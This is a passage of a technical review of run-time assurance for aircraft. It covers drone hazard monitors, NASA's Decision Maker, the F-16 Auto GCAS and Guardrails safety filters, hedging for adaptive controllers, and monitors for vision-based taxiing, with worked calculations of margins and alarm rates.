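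The design looks weakest in what the drone does after the autopilot changes mode, which the tests did not evaluate. The last intervention in flight 97 was a command to descend immediately over a dense virtual crowd, in a narrow gap between two buildings. The pilot took over within seconds, but a drone left alone over a real city would have come down among the people. A controlled descent is better than a fall, but this drone was working properly, so flying on to clear ground would probably have been safer.

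The ranking can also fail when two hazards need different responses. In both flights, an order to fly to a landing point overrode a hover near a building. A drone in that position may need to stop or climb before flying to the landing point, but the ranking allows only one response and doesn't check the route.

Every response also relied on the autopilot that the monitor was supposed to guard against. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full design would need a separate, highly assured controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the drone. This makes it hard to say how much the monitor would improve safety in service. Neogi, Young and Dill regard this as a general difficulty with run-time monitoring and propose a measure to address it in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2022), which they call assurance efficacy.

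### The Decision Maker: checking where a response leads

The Decision Maker, an earlier system from NASA and Vanderbilt University, predicts the result of a response before choosing it. Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues described it in 2019 in *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*. Diagnostic software first identifies which part has failed and what the aircraft can no longer do safely. If the precision altimeter breaks, for instance, the aircraft might have to stay at least 30 ft above the ground.

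The Decision Maker then tries actions in order, starting with those that disturb the mission least: continuing as planned, switching to spare equipment, skipping a waypoint, diverting, landing at the nearest safe place and finally releasing a parachute. For each action, it predicts the aircraft's position and battery charge and checks them against the current limits. If the action passes, it plans the next leg in the same way until the plan reaches a landing place. If a check fails, it goes back and tries the next option. It accepts the first complete plan that passes.

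The researchers demonstrated this on another eight-rotor drone, which was surveying a field from a height of about 4 m. Two minutes into the flight, they made its simulated laser altimeter fail. The drone's altitude readings now disagreed, but the fault could have been in the laser, the barometer or the GPS. The Decision Maker ordered a 4 m climb to find out. The barometer and GPS readings rose while the laser reading stayed the same, which identified the laser as the failed sensor. The search then went through these options:

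| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Continue the survey | Rejected, because the survey needed the laser |
| Switch to a spare | Rejected, because there was no second laser |
| Skip part of the route | Rejected, because the mission did not allow it |
| Divert to the southern landing spot | Rejected, because crossing a fence needed precise height |
| Divert to the north-western spot | Rejected, because every route crossed airspace reserved for other drones |
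| Divert to the third spot | Accepted |

The drone flew to the third spot, where a safety pilot landed it by hand. The climb is a useful addition to the usual responses because it lets the aircraft gather information before abandoning its mission. But it takes time and would be dangerous under a bridge, so the software allows it only at certain waypoints.

The Langley monitor picks the most urgent response, while the Decision Maker picks the mildest one that passes its checks. Suppose a drone is 600 m from home with 200 s of battery left. Flying home at 6 m/s takes 100 s, and landing might take another 30 s. The Langley rule would land the drone wherever it was, whereas the Decision Maker could bring it home with 70 s to spare. In flight 115, the pilot stopped the automatic landing, hovered while the ground operator confirmed the low battery, and then flew back towards the launch point to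 land.

The milder choice is better only if the predictions are right. If the battery actually had 110 s left, the drone would reach home but run out of power during the landing. The Langley rules are also easier to test, because a short table has few combinations while a search can produce many plans. Schumann and colleagues consider the Decision Maker safety-critical and leave its verification to future work. Their demonstration used few of its advanced features. A sensible combination would use fixed rules when the drone has only seconds to respond and a search when it has longer.

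### When the aircraft should wait for the pilot

An aircraft should act without waiting for the pilot if the pilot's answer would arrive too late for the response to work. A drone flying at 10 m/s, 60 m from a building, must start braking 12.5 m from the wall, so it has 4.75 s before it must brake. If the pilot needs 5 s to read an alert and reply, the drone should brake first and send the explanation afterwards. The drone with the low battery has 70 s before it must turn for home, so it can hover and prompt the pilot for a decision. If no answer comes by the deadline, it should fly home without one.

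How easily the pilot can undo the action also matters. The pilot can cancel a hover at once, so the Langley monitor uses it near obstacles to stop the drone while the pilot takes over. A parachute ends the flight, so whenever there is time, a person should decide whether to deploy it.

The best time to consult the operator is before take-off. *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that warned operators about hazardous parts of a flight plan while they could still change it. Once the drone was flying, the Langley design left few decisions to the operator. In the 2022 table, only one of the 16 combinations of likelihood and severity, an improbable but catastrophic loss of control, refers the decision to someone on the ground.

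*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot for an air taxi that instead left the final decision to the pilot. The copilot, which was tested in a flight simulator, followed hand-written rules. It compared positions from GPS, a laser sensor and an inertial unit, which tracks movement from accelerations and rotations. It treated a sensor as reliable if the position it reported was close enough to that of at least one other sensor. When tall buildings disturbed the GPS, the copilot warned the pilot and recommended another source, and the aircraft switched only if the pilot agreed.

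The researchers also built a formal model of the pilot and copilot together and proved nine properties of it. One was that the aircraft does not change sensors if the pilot disagrees. Another was that, if the aircraft is using an unreliable sensor, either the pilot rejected the warning, the sensor has only just failed, or no reliable alternative was available a moment earlier. These proofs show that the software follows the pilot's decision, but that decision may be wrong. Two sensors with the same error would also pass as reliable.

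The modelling and simulation exposed nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, two arose in translating its rules for the checking software, one was in its requirements and one was in the assumptions about the pilot. In the most worrying error, the copilot recommended a replacement sensor without checking whether it was reliable. A pilot who followed the advice could have replaced one bad position reading with another. The copilot also ignored the pilot's choice of landing place after an aborted landing, which defeats the purpose of giving the pilot authority.

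The proofs assume that the pilot always answers a warning, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave late or missing answers to later work. Under their written rule, if the pilot didn't answer, the aircraft would keep using the suspect sensor, just as it would if the pilot disagreed with the warning. That is a poor default in a street between tall buildings. It would be safer to give the pilot a deadline and, if no answer came by then, switch to a sensor that has passed the reliability check.

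### What to do when the link is lost

Before take-off, the operator has to choose how the drone will respond to a lost radio link. In the 2022 Langley design, the drone flies to a landing point if it loses the pilot's control radio. If it loses only the link to the ground station, it holds its position, which makes sense because the pilot can still fly it.

Flight 115 included an unplanned test. As the drone approached a virtual building, the ground-station signal became weak. The autopilot's failsafe reacted before the monitor did and sent the drone towards a landing point. The pilot still had the control radio and used it to stop the drone, then waited about a minute for the signal to recover before continuing the flight.

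The outcome was good, but it showed that two safety functions on one aircraft can respond differently to the same fault. The failsafe flew the drone away, whereas the 2022 design would have made it hover. Designers need to decide which function has priority, and Ancel and colleagues list such coordination as further work. Without the pilot, a brief loss of signal would have ended the mission. Making the drone wait a set time before leaving would avoid this, provided it has enough battery and a safe place to hover.

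A lost control link also makes the ranking problem more serious, because the command to fly to a landing point overrides the command to hover near obstacles, and the pilot can no longer intervene. The operator should therefore check the return route in advance, including its height. If satellite navigation also fails, the drone cannot fly the route, and the monitor makes it land where it is.

A large fixed-wing aircraft may share airspace with airliners. Controllers need to know in advance where it will go if the link fails, so that they can keep other traffic away. According to AIN (2025), NASA has worked with the company Reliable Robotics on plans to simulate lost links and human-supervised collision avoidance for such aircraft.

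### Setting the threshold for an alert

The limits on the Langley drone, such as 50 ft and 200 s, were settings with no stated rate of missed alerts. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) calculates a threshold from data and puts an upper bound on that rate. In its example, a test pilot flies an aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown. The pilot applies rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second, and should abort before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g.

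The researchers simulated this manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft until they had 50 unsafe flights. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 s ahead from its last three readings. The monitor compares each prediction with stored examples from safe and unsafe flights:

score = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)²

A low score means the aircraft appears to be heading for trouble. The monitor here is itself a learned component, but it only advises the pilot.

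To set the threshold, the researchers score each unsafe example against the others and sort the results from lowest to highest. If N is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the acceptable rate of missed alerts, the threshold is score number k in the list:

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 50 examples and a limit of 10%, this gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th score. The monitor gives an alert whenever the current score is at or below the threshold. A new unsafe flight is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions in the ranking, so the chance of an alert in time is at least 46/51, or about 90%. Fifty examples are too few for a limit of 1%, because the threshold would be the 51st score. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe examples, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

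The guarantee holds only if the real aircraft comes from the same range of possibilities as the simulated ones. It is also an average over many flights, so a particular aircraft may do worse. In tests on 500 simulated flights, the rate of missed alerts stayed below the chosen limit. Nobody has yet shown that this method achieves the same result in a real aircraft.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. Reducing the rate of missed alerts requires a higher threshold, which causes more safe flights to trigger a warning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 manoeuvres are unsafe, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The pilot gets about 50 false alarms and nine real warnings, so only 15% of the alerts are justified, even though the system meets its guarantee.

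Feldman and colleagues found that a simpler method gave fewer false alarms than their more general one. The simpler method predicted the sideways acceleration and calibrated an alert on that number alone. The general method is therefore most useful when nobody can express the danger as a simple limit, for example when it depends on a pilot's judgement or a long structural calculation.

A warning of 0.25 s also gives a person very little time to notice it, understand it and move the controls, and it would come far too late for the remote pilot who needs 5 s. A longer warning would require predicting further ahead, which is usually less accurate and so likely to cause more false alarms. With so little time, it would make more sense to connect the alert to an automatic response and inform the pilot afterwards.

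## The F-16 flights: limiting a pilot or a learned controller near the edge of safety

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which pulls up an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Any explanation comes after the manoeuvre. Hobbs and Li point out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, but they still treat it as run-time assurance, with the pilot as the function that is difficult to verify. A pilot can faint, become disoriented or stare at a target for too long, and Auto GCAS has to work in all these cases.

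A newer system called Guardrails flew in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 used for testing autonomous control. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. Guardrails therefore intervenes earlier and more gradually than Auto GCAS, which does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely.

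### Auto GCAS: predict, wait and pull up

In 2016 a student F-16 pilot fainted during a turn at more than 8 g, which made his body weigh more than eight times as much as normal and drained blood from his brain. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 ft in seconds while the instructor called on the radio for him to recover. With less than four seconds left, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a 5 g climb.

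The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If a crash looks likely, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot can override it, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA.

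The height an aircraft needs to recover depends on its speed and dive angle, so a fixed trigger height would not work. Suppose an F-16 is diving at a steady 200 m/s and takes 1 s to roll level before it pulls 5 g. In a 30° dive, it loses 100 m during the roll and about 135 m during the pull-up, so it must start recovering at least 235 m above the ground. In a 60° dive, it needs about 650 m. A system that always acted at 650 m would interrupt the shallower dive about four seconds too early.

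Those four seconds matter because fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. The system's first save came during a steep strafing attack, when it recovered the aircraft just over 500 ft above the ground, an AFRL manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Why pilots accept a system that waits

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance can switch it off. Hobbs and Li explain that Auto GCAS therefore acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. An alert pilot should rarely notice it.

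Suppose an early-acting system prevents 99% of crashes when switched on, but half the pilots turn it off. It would then prevent only about half of all crashes. A later-acting system that prevents 95% and stays on in every aircraft would do much better. The simple recovery also helps, because pilots can easily understand a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up.

Acting late leaves little height for errors. If pulling out of the 30° dive takes 235 m and the system waits until exactly that height, a terrain map that is 20 m too low at that spot would cause a crash. The designers therefore have to add a margin for errors in the map, the position and the aircraft's response, but every extra metre of margin makes an unnecessary pull-up more likely.

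A learned controller would not switch the protection off after a false alarm, so designers could set the protection to intervene earlier than they would for a pilot and accept some loss of performance. They would still have to consider any people on board or supervising the flight, who may lose confidence in the aircraft if the protection keeps interrupting the controller.

### The service record

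AFRL's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 550 would fail. This is much stronger evidence than a handful of successes in service, although test pilots chose the conditions.

The Air Force introduced the system on its F-16s in 2014. By AFRL's count, it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots up to a recovery in July 2020. Lockheed Martin now credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company repeated these figures when it announced that Israeli F-16s would receive the system. Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 lives the Air Force once expected to save over the remaining life of its F-16 fleet.

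Fabara (2012) reports 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground under control, killing 24 people. At that rate of between two and three accidents a year, a dozen saves since 2014 is plausible, and investigators could reconstruct each one from recordings.

The list of saves is less useful for calculating a success rate, because it does not show how many crashes Auto GCAS failed to prevent, how often it pulled up unnecessarily or how many hours the equipped aircraft flew. The same kind of omission had once held the programme back. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that an earlier accident study gave no flying hours, so nobody could calculate rates from it. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat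 or mechanical failure.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. The figures behind this claim are missing, so it is better treated as an estimate than as a measured result. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in April 2026, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026), so it evidently considers the system worth more investment.

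### How Guardrails measures the remaining margin

Auto GCAS suits limits that pilots rarely approach. It is less suitable for an aircraft that has to fly along the edge of a permitted area for minutes at a time, because each full takeover would interrupt the flight. Guardrails, a safety filter for this case, changes the pilot's commands but not the sensor readings.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, start with a constraint function h(x), where x is the aircraft's state. The function is zero or positive when the aircraft is within its limits. For an altitude floor it is simply

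h(x) = altitude − minimum altitude

For a ceiling, the margin h is the ceiling's altitude minus the aircraft's. For a geofence, the software computes h by converting the distance to the boundary into a measure of the time left before the aircraft crosses it. If several limits apply, h is the smallest of their margins.

As with the car heading for a wall, a positive h does not make the aircraft safe. Guardrails therefore simulates what would happen if the backup took over immediately. The backup flies a level 180° turn, to the left or right depending on which is shorter. The simulation gives a second margin:

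h_I(x) = the smaller of (lowest h during the simulated turn) and (h_b at its end)

The function h_b is zero or positive only if the aircraft has completed the turn. The safe set is all states with h_I ≥ 0. Suppose an aircraft is diving steeply 1,000 ft above the floor and would sink another 900 ft before the backup could level it. Its h is 1,000 ft, but its real margin, h_I, is only 100 ft.

### Blending the two commands

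Guardrails then mixes the two commands:

k = (1 − λ) × desired + λ × backup

λ = exp(−β × max(0, h_I))

The desired command comes from the pilot. The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is zero. The constant β sets how close the aircraft gets to the limit before the backup has much influence.

In the following example, β is 0.01 per foot. The pilot pushes the nose down, commanding a load factor of 0 g, while the backup commands 2 g to pull up. (The load factor is lift divided by weight, so an aircraft in steady level flight has a load factor of 1 g.)

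| Margin h_I | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ft | 0.05 | 0.10 g |
| 100 ft | 0.37 | 0.74 g |
| 50 ft | 0.61 | 1.21 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 2.00 g |

At 100 ft of margin, the aircraft still gets less than the 1 g it needs to fly level, so its path keeps curving downwards. This is acceptable because the margin already includes the height the recovery would use. If β were 0.05 instead, λ at 100 ft would be below 0.01. The pilot would keep almost full control for longer, but the backup would have to take over more abruptly.

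Blending can also weaken a helpful command. If the pilot in this example pulls up at 3 g with 100 ft of margin, the aircraft receives only 2.63 g. The effect fades as the aircraft moves away from the floor and its margin grows. Many other safety filters avoid this weakening by solving an optimisation problem at every instant to find the safe command closest to the pilot's. When the margin comes from a simulation, this requires calculating how the whole simulated path would change with each of the aircraft's state variables. Singletary and colleagues chose blending because that calculation takes a lot of computing for a model as large as theirs, which has eight state variables.

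### Why the aircraft stays in the safe set, and when it might not

At the boundary of the safe set, h_I is zero and λ is 1, so the pilot's command has no effect and the aircraft follows the backup. By definition, the backup can complete its turn from there without breaking a limit, so the aircraft cannot cross the boundary. The proof assumes that the aircraft starts inside the safe set, that the functions involved vary continuously with the state, and that the backup keeps the aircraft safe indefinitely once the turn is complete.

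The last condition is easy to meet with one straight geofence, because an aircraft that has turned around can fly away from it indefinitely. In a closed area, the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side, so the backup would have to end in a circling pattern.

The proof also assumes a simplified aircraft. Singletary and colleagues model the F-16 as a point mass that always flies where its nose points, with no wind or changes in airspeed. They assume that roll rate and load factor follow each command with a simple lag. Leaving out wind could matter near a fence, because an aircraft flying at 200 m/s and 60° of bank needs about 18 s to turn parallel to a fence it was approaching head-on. In that time, a 20 m/s wind toward the fence would carry it about 370 m closer.

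The missing airspeed equation may be more serious. The paper's conclusion mentions rapid losses of speed during some tests and proposes limits on pitch and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) to prevent them. A wing produces less lift at low speed, so a slow aircraft may be unable to fly the tight turn the simulation assumes. In that case, the calculated margin would be too large just when the pilot needs the backup.

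### What happened in the flights

The researchers tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, completing 14 test points over five flights. Each time, a human pilot tried to break the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
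| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The limits held, with some bobbing up and down |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 s | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, about 5° nose down | The aircraft banked to about 60° and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight load-factor overshoots |

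Guardrails limited the load factor by clipping commands to the permitted range rather than by blending, so the overshoots do not contradict the proof about blending. In the model, the load factor cannot overshoot a command within this range, but the real controls respond in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a small margin in the commands or using a better model. An overshoot of a fraction of a g is minor at a 4 g limit, but a similar error would not be minor at the aircraft's structural limit.

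The limits also affect one another. A level turn needs a load factor of 1/cos(bank angle), which is 2 g at 60° and 3.9 g at 75°. A 4 g limit therefore rules out level turns much steeper than the 75° the jet reached in one of the combined tests. At 200 m/s, a 75° turn has a radius of about 1.1 km, compared with 2.4 km at 60°. Lowering the load limit to protect the pilot would force the aircraft to turn away from the fence much earlier.

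The aircraft bobbed because the pilot and the backup shared control. When the backup pushed the aircraft away from the altitude limit, λ fell and the pilot regained enough authority to push it back. A smaller β or a stronger backup manoeuvre would probably reduce the bobbing, but the pilot would have less control near the limit. The researchers deliberately kept the pilot's authority high, and λ never reached 1 during the altitude test. They also found that Guardrails began to act rather far from the floor, and a smaller β would make it act even farther away.

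The results are encouraging, especially because the pilot was trying to defeat the system. But 14 successes in 14 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%, at the same 95% confidence level as before. The floor and fence were virtual boundaries in open air, so the flights did not test what happens when a terrain map or a position estimate is wrong.

### Replacing the human pilot with a learned agent

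The paper's introduction says that Guardrails supervises both human and AI pilots, but in every reported flight it filtered a human pilot's commands. The proof would also cover a neural network, because whatever the pilot's training or judgement, it requires only that the commands do not jump as the aircraft's state changes. However, a network can change its commands much faster than a person can move a stick. Such rapid changes might excite movements that the simplified model leaves out, and tests with a human deliberately trying to exceed the limits would not reveal them.

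Singletary and colleagues mention that an AI pilot can fly the X-62A fully autonomously, but they do not describe such a flight or say who could take over from the AI pilot. In their own tests, the human pilot could take over from Guardrails and did so at the end of the combined fence and floor test.

With a learned agent in control, a pilot on board would need two ways to intervene. One should disconnect the agent but leave the filter running, because a pilot who takes over suddenly near a limit is likely to need its protection. The other should disconnect both, in case the filter is causing the problem. A single switch would give the pilot the same sort of all-or-nothing choice that the King Air's crew faced with Autoland.

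NASA and Boeing had already flown learned components on another fighter, a modified F-15B, in a programme that ran from 1999 to 2009. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first flights used networks trained in advance to estimate how the aircraft responded to its controls. From 2003 the networks could update these estimates in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of them. In the second phase, from 2006 to 2008, a network that kept learning in flight added corrections to the commands.

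The researchers compared the aircraft's handling with and without this network. The network improved pitch control when the aircraft had structural damage. With faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from slightly better pitch control to occasional rolling oscillations that the pilot's own inputs sustained. Later changes, such as making the network ignore small errors, gave better results. In 2009 NASA began a new project on adaptive controllers that would be easier to understand and verify.

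Pilot-induced oscillations occur when a pilot's corrections arrive too late and add to the movement they should stop. An adaptive network can make these oscillations more likely because it changes the aircraft's response while the pilot is still getting used to it. A safety filter and an adaptive controller can interfere with each other in a similar way.

### When a filter misleads a controller that adapts

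*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated fixed-wing drone. A conventional controller flies the drone using a mathematical model of it. A neural network, trained by trial and error on drones with randomly altered aerodynamics, corrects for differences between the model and the drone. It adjusts 12 estimates of these differences, which the controller uses to change its commands, rather than moving the control surfaces directly. A safety filter then changes each command as little as needed to keep roll and pitch within 30° and the rotation rates within their own limits.

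The network adjusts its estimates by comparing the drone's movement with the movement a reference model predicts. Suppose the controller commands a roll acceleration of 10°/s², but the filter allows only 6°/s² because the drone is near its roll limit. If the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft, are also 10% weaker than the model assumes, the actual acceleration is 5.4°/s². The shortfall is 4.6°/s², of which the filter caused 4°/s². If the network treats the whole shortfall as model error, it will greatly overcorrect for the weak ailerons. The controller will then issue stronger commands, the filter will cut them back further, and the estimates will keep growing.

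The solution is to subtract the filter's change from the reference model's prediction as well. The reference model then predicts 6°/s², and the network receives only the real error of 0.6°/s². Engineers originally developed this method, called hedging, for control surfaces that had reached the end of their travel.

The equations show why it works. Let e be the drone's tracking error, K a positive constant set by the conventional controller, a the network's correction, Δ the effect of the model error and v the amount the filter removes. In simplified form, with rates of change on the left:

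- Actual drone: e′ = −K·e + a + Δ − v
- Reference model with hedging: r′ = −K·r − v
- Difference m = e − r: m′ = −K·m + a + Δ

The filter's change v cancels out, so the network can bring the difference to zero by setting a = −Δ, which is the correction it should make. Without hedging, the reference model has no −v term, and the difference follows m′ = −K·m + a + Δ − v. The network would then need a = v − Δ, which would undo the filter's change as well as correct the model.

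Raguse and colleagues trained the network for 130 million steps and tested it on one flight with changes of course, height and speed. The conventional controller alone followed its roll commands well but its pitch commands poorly, and it exceeded the roll limit. With the network, the filter and hedging, the drone followed its commands accurately except at about 35 s and 65 s, when the filter intervened because the commands would have taken the drone beyond its limits.

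When the researchers removed hedging, the network's estimates rose to the maximum the software allowed. Raguse and colleagues warn that this could make the drone less stable, but they do not report a loss of control. The wrong estimates may be most dangerous after the filter stops intervening, when nothing cuts back the excessive corrections. Capping the estimates limits this danger but does not remove its cause.

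The simulation shows how the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of how well the whole system would perform. It covers one flight, and the paper gives neither a table of errors nor results from repeated runs. The conventional controller was also tested without the safety filter, so the simulation does not show how much the network would add to a conventional controller that had the filter.

Hedging is still useful if a part fails, because it removes only the filter's effect from the comparison. If an aileron became weaker in flight, the resulting error would still reach the network, which could correct it. The filter has more trouble with a sudden fault because it relies on a separate estimate of the model error and assumes that this error changes no faster than a known rate. A surface that jammed abruptly would break that assumption, and the filter might allow an unsafe command until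 the estimate caught up. No change to the estimates could restore the required rotation if the remaining surfaces could no longer produce it.

An adaptive controller flying under Guardrails would need similar information, and for more of the flight. The drone's filter leaves safe commands unchanged, so hedging has no effect until the filter intervenes. Guardrails, however, mixes in some of the backup's command at every finite margin. In the earlier example, the backup's share is still 5% at 300 ft, which an adaptive controller could misidentify as a small but persistent fault in the aircraft.

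## Learned vision for taxiing and landing: when to slow, stop or go around

Guardrails and Auto GCAS calculate their safety margins from the aircraft's measured position. If a neural network estimates that position from a camera image, an error in the estimate makes the margin wrong. Researchers often study this problem with taxiing aircraft, which move slowly on a flat surface and can stop when the estimate looks doubtful. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop, so it needs a different response.

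### How a wrong estimate leads off the runway

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes a taxiing system for an uncrewed aircraft. A camera on the wing points towards the nose. From each image, a neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters estimates the cross-track error, the distance between the nose wheel and the centreline. Conventional software then steers the aircraft. He and Schumann analysed a similar system at NASA in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*. That system also estimates the heading error, the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. A main safety goal is to avoid a runway excursion, in which the aircraft runs off the side or end of the paved surface.

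A constant error in the estimated position shifts the aircraft sideways. If the network always estimates that the aircraft is 3 m further left than it is, the controller steers right until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft settles 3 m to the right of the centreline. An estimate that stops responding to the aircraft's movement is more dangerous, because steering never brings it to zero.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) simulates an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s with 5 m between its front and rear wheels. Its controller applies 0.74° of steering for each metre of estimated cross-track error, and the runway edges are 10 m from the centreline. Suppose this aircraft starts on the centreline, but the network keeps estimating that it is 3 m to the left and pointing straight ahead. The controller holds 2.2° of right steering, which turns the aircraft in a circle with a radius of about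 129 m. The aircraft is only 0.1 m off the centreline after 1 s and 0.9 m after 3 s, but it leaves the runway after about 10 s.

How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) give the example of skid marks that confuse TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. The aircraft recovers from errors over a short patch of marks, but a long patch could lead it off the runway. They suggest requiring that the cross-track error not exceed 2.5 m for more than 10 time steps. Their monitors predict a violation early enough for a contingency action to work. They recommend basing such a monitor on reliable data, such as the weather and time of day, and possibly leaving out the camera image and the network's output.

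Better training can remove some of these errors. In an earlier analysis of TaxiNet, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues found failures in the system and traced their causes. Retraining on synthetic images eliminated several of the failures, but not all.

He and Schumann compared two networks for the same task. One had a small bias when the cross-track error was negative, while the other did better there but made substantial errors at larger positive values. Both still steered the simulated aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. They propose a monitor that switches to the other network when the active one performs badly, and to a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. This would avoid some unnecessary stops, but both networks may fail on a scene that was missing from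 their training. For example, training images from normal runs along the whole runway do not cover an aircraft that enters halfway down.

### Monitors that slow or halt the aircraft

In 2020 Collins Aerospace demonstrated run-time assurance for taxiing on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, following the ASTM F3269 standard for bounding unverified functions. The network guides the steering, while three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

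| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Conventional vision | Finds the painted line from edges and patterns | Satellite data are missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time | Neither of the others is available |

The order makes sense because of how errors grow. A sideways velocity error of 0.05 m/s adds up to 3 m in a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of 0.5 m after 10 s but 18 m after a minute, so the inertial monitor can cover only a short gap. Conventional vision measures the distance to the line anew in each image, so its error does not build up this way. The system therefore uses conventional vision to correct the satellite position, and starts the inertial monitor from the best estimate available.

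A selector continually chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. The aircraft steers by the network rather than by these monitors because Collins Aerospace expects the network to provide better accuracy and performance. The monitors need only be accurate enough to keep the aircraft on the pavement. If the satellite monitor were consistently more accurate than the network, there would be little reason to keep the network.

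The contingency manager uses the selected estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Suppose the monitor estimates that an aircraft is 3 m from the centreline, with a possible error of 1 m. The aircraft is pointing 8° away from the centreline, and its brakes can slow it at 1 m/s². At 10 m/s it needs 50 m to stop and moves another 7 m sideways, so it could end up 11 m from the centreline, past a runway edge at 10 m. At 5 m/s it needs 12.5 m, moves 1.7 m sideways and stops within 5.7 m of the centreline.

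Slowing early therefore leaves room to halt later. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall, so the aircraft may not need to halt. Another monitor checks whether the current image resembles the training data, and the system uses the result in deciding whether the aircraft may recover from a slow or halt command. This kind of stricter condition for lifting a command suits a learned component.

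Collins Aerospace generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with a proof that the software meets them. It used a tool called AGREE to check that the parts of the architecture work together. Each part has a contract that specifies what the part guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Collins assembled the safety argument with another tool, Resolute.

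None of this proves that the network is accurate or that the specifications require the right behaviour. The selector also depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty. If the satellite monitor reports an uncertainty of 1 m when its error is really 4 m, the selector may choose it over a better monitor and still meet its specification.

Collins Aerospace deliberately trained the networks badly for the tests. One network trained only on morning images had to taxi at 16:00, and another trained only on afternoon images had to taxi at 12:00. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace reports only individual runs and does not count runway departures or unnecessary stops, so the results show that the mechanism can work but give no failure rate.

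### Several alarms in a row

In the demonstration, the aircraft had to stay on the runway and make as few unnecessary stops as possible. A more sensitive monitor helps keep the aircraft on the runway but causes more unnecessary stops. A stopped aircraft blocks the runway, possibly for another that is about to land.

Suppose a monitor checks 10 images per second, raises a false alarm on 1% of the images that the network reads correctly, and misses 10% of those it reads wrongly. During a three-minute taxi, it would check 1,800 images and raise 18 false alarms on average. An aircraft that halted at the first alarm would almost never finish a taxi without stopping.

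The designers could require k alarms in a row before halting. If errors in successive images are independent, the approximate results for N images, a false-alarm rate f and a detection rate d are:

- Chance of an unnecessary halt = 1 − exp(−N × fᵏ × (1 − f))
- Average number of images before a justified halt = (1/dᵏ − 1)/(1 − d)

| Alarms in a row | Taxis with an unnecessary halt | Average delay before a justified halt |
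|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost all | 0.11 s |
| 2 | 16% | 0.23 s |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.37 s |
| 4 | 0.002% | 0.52 s |

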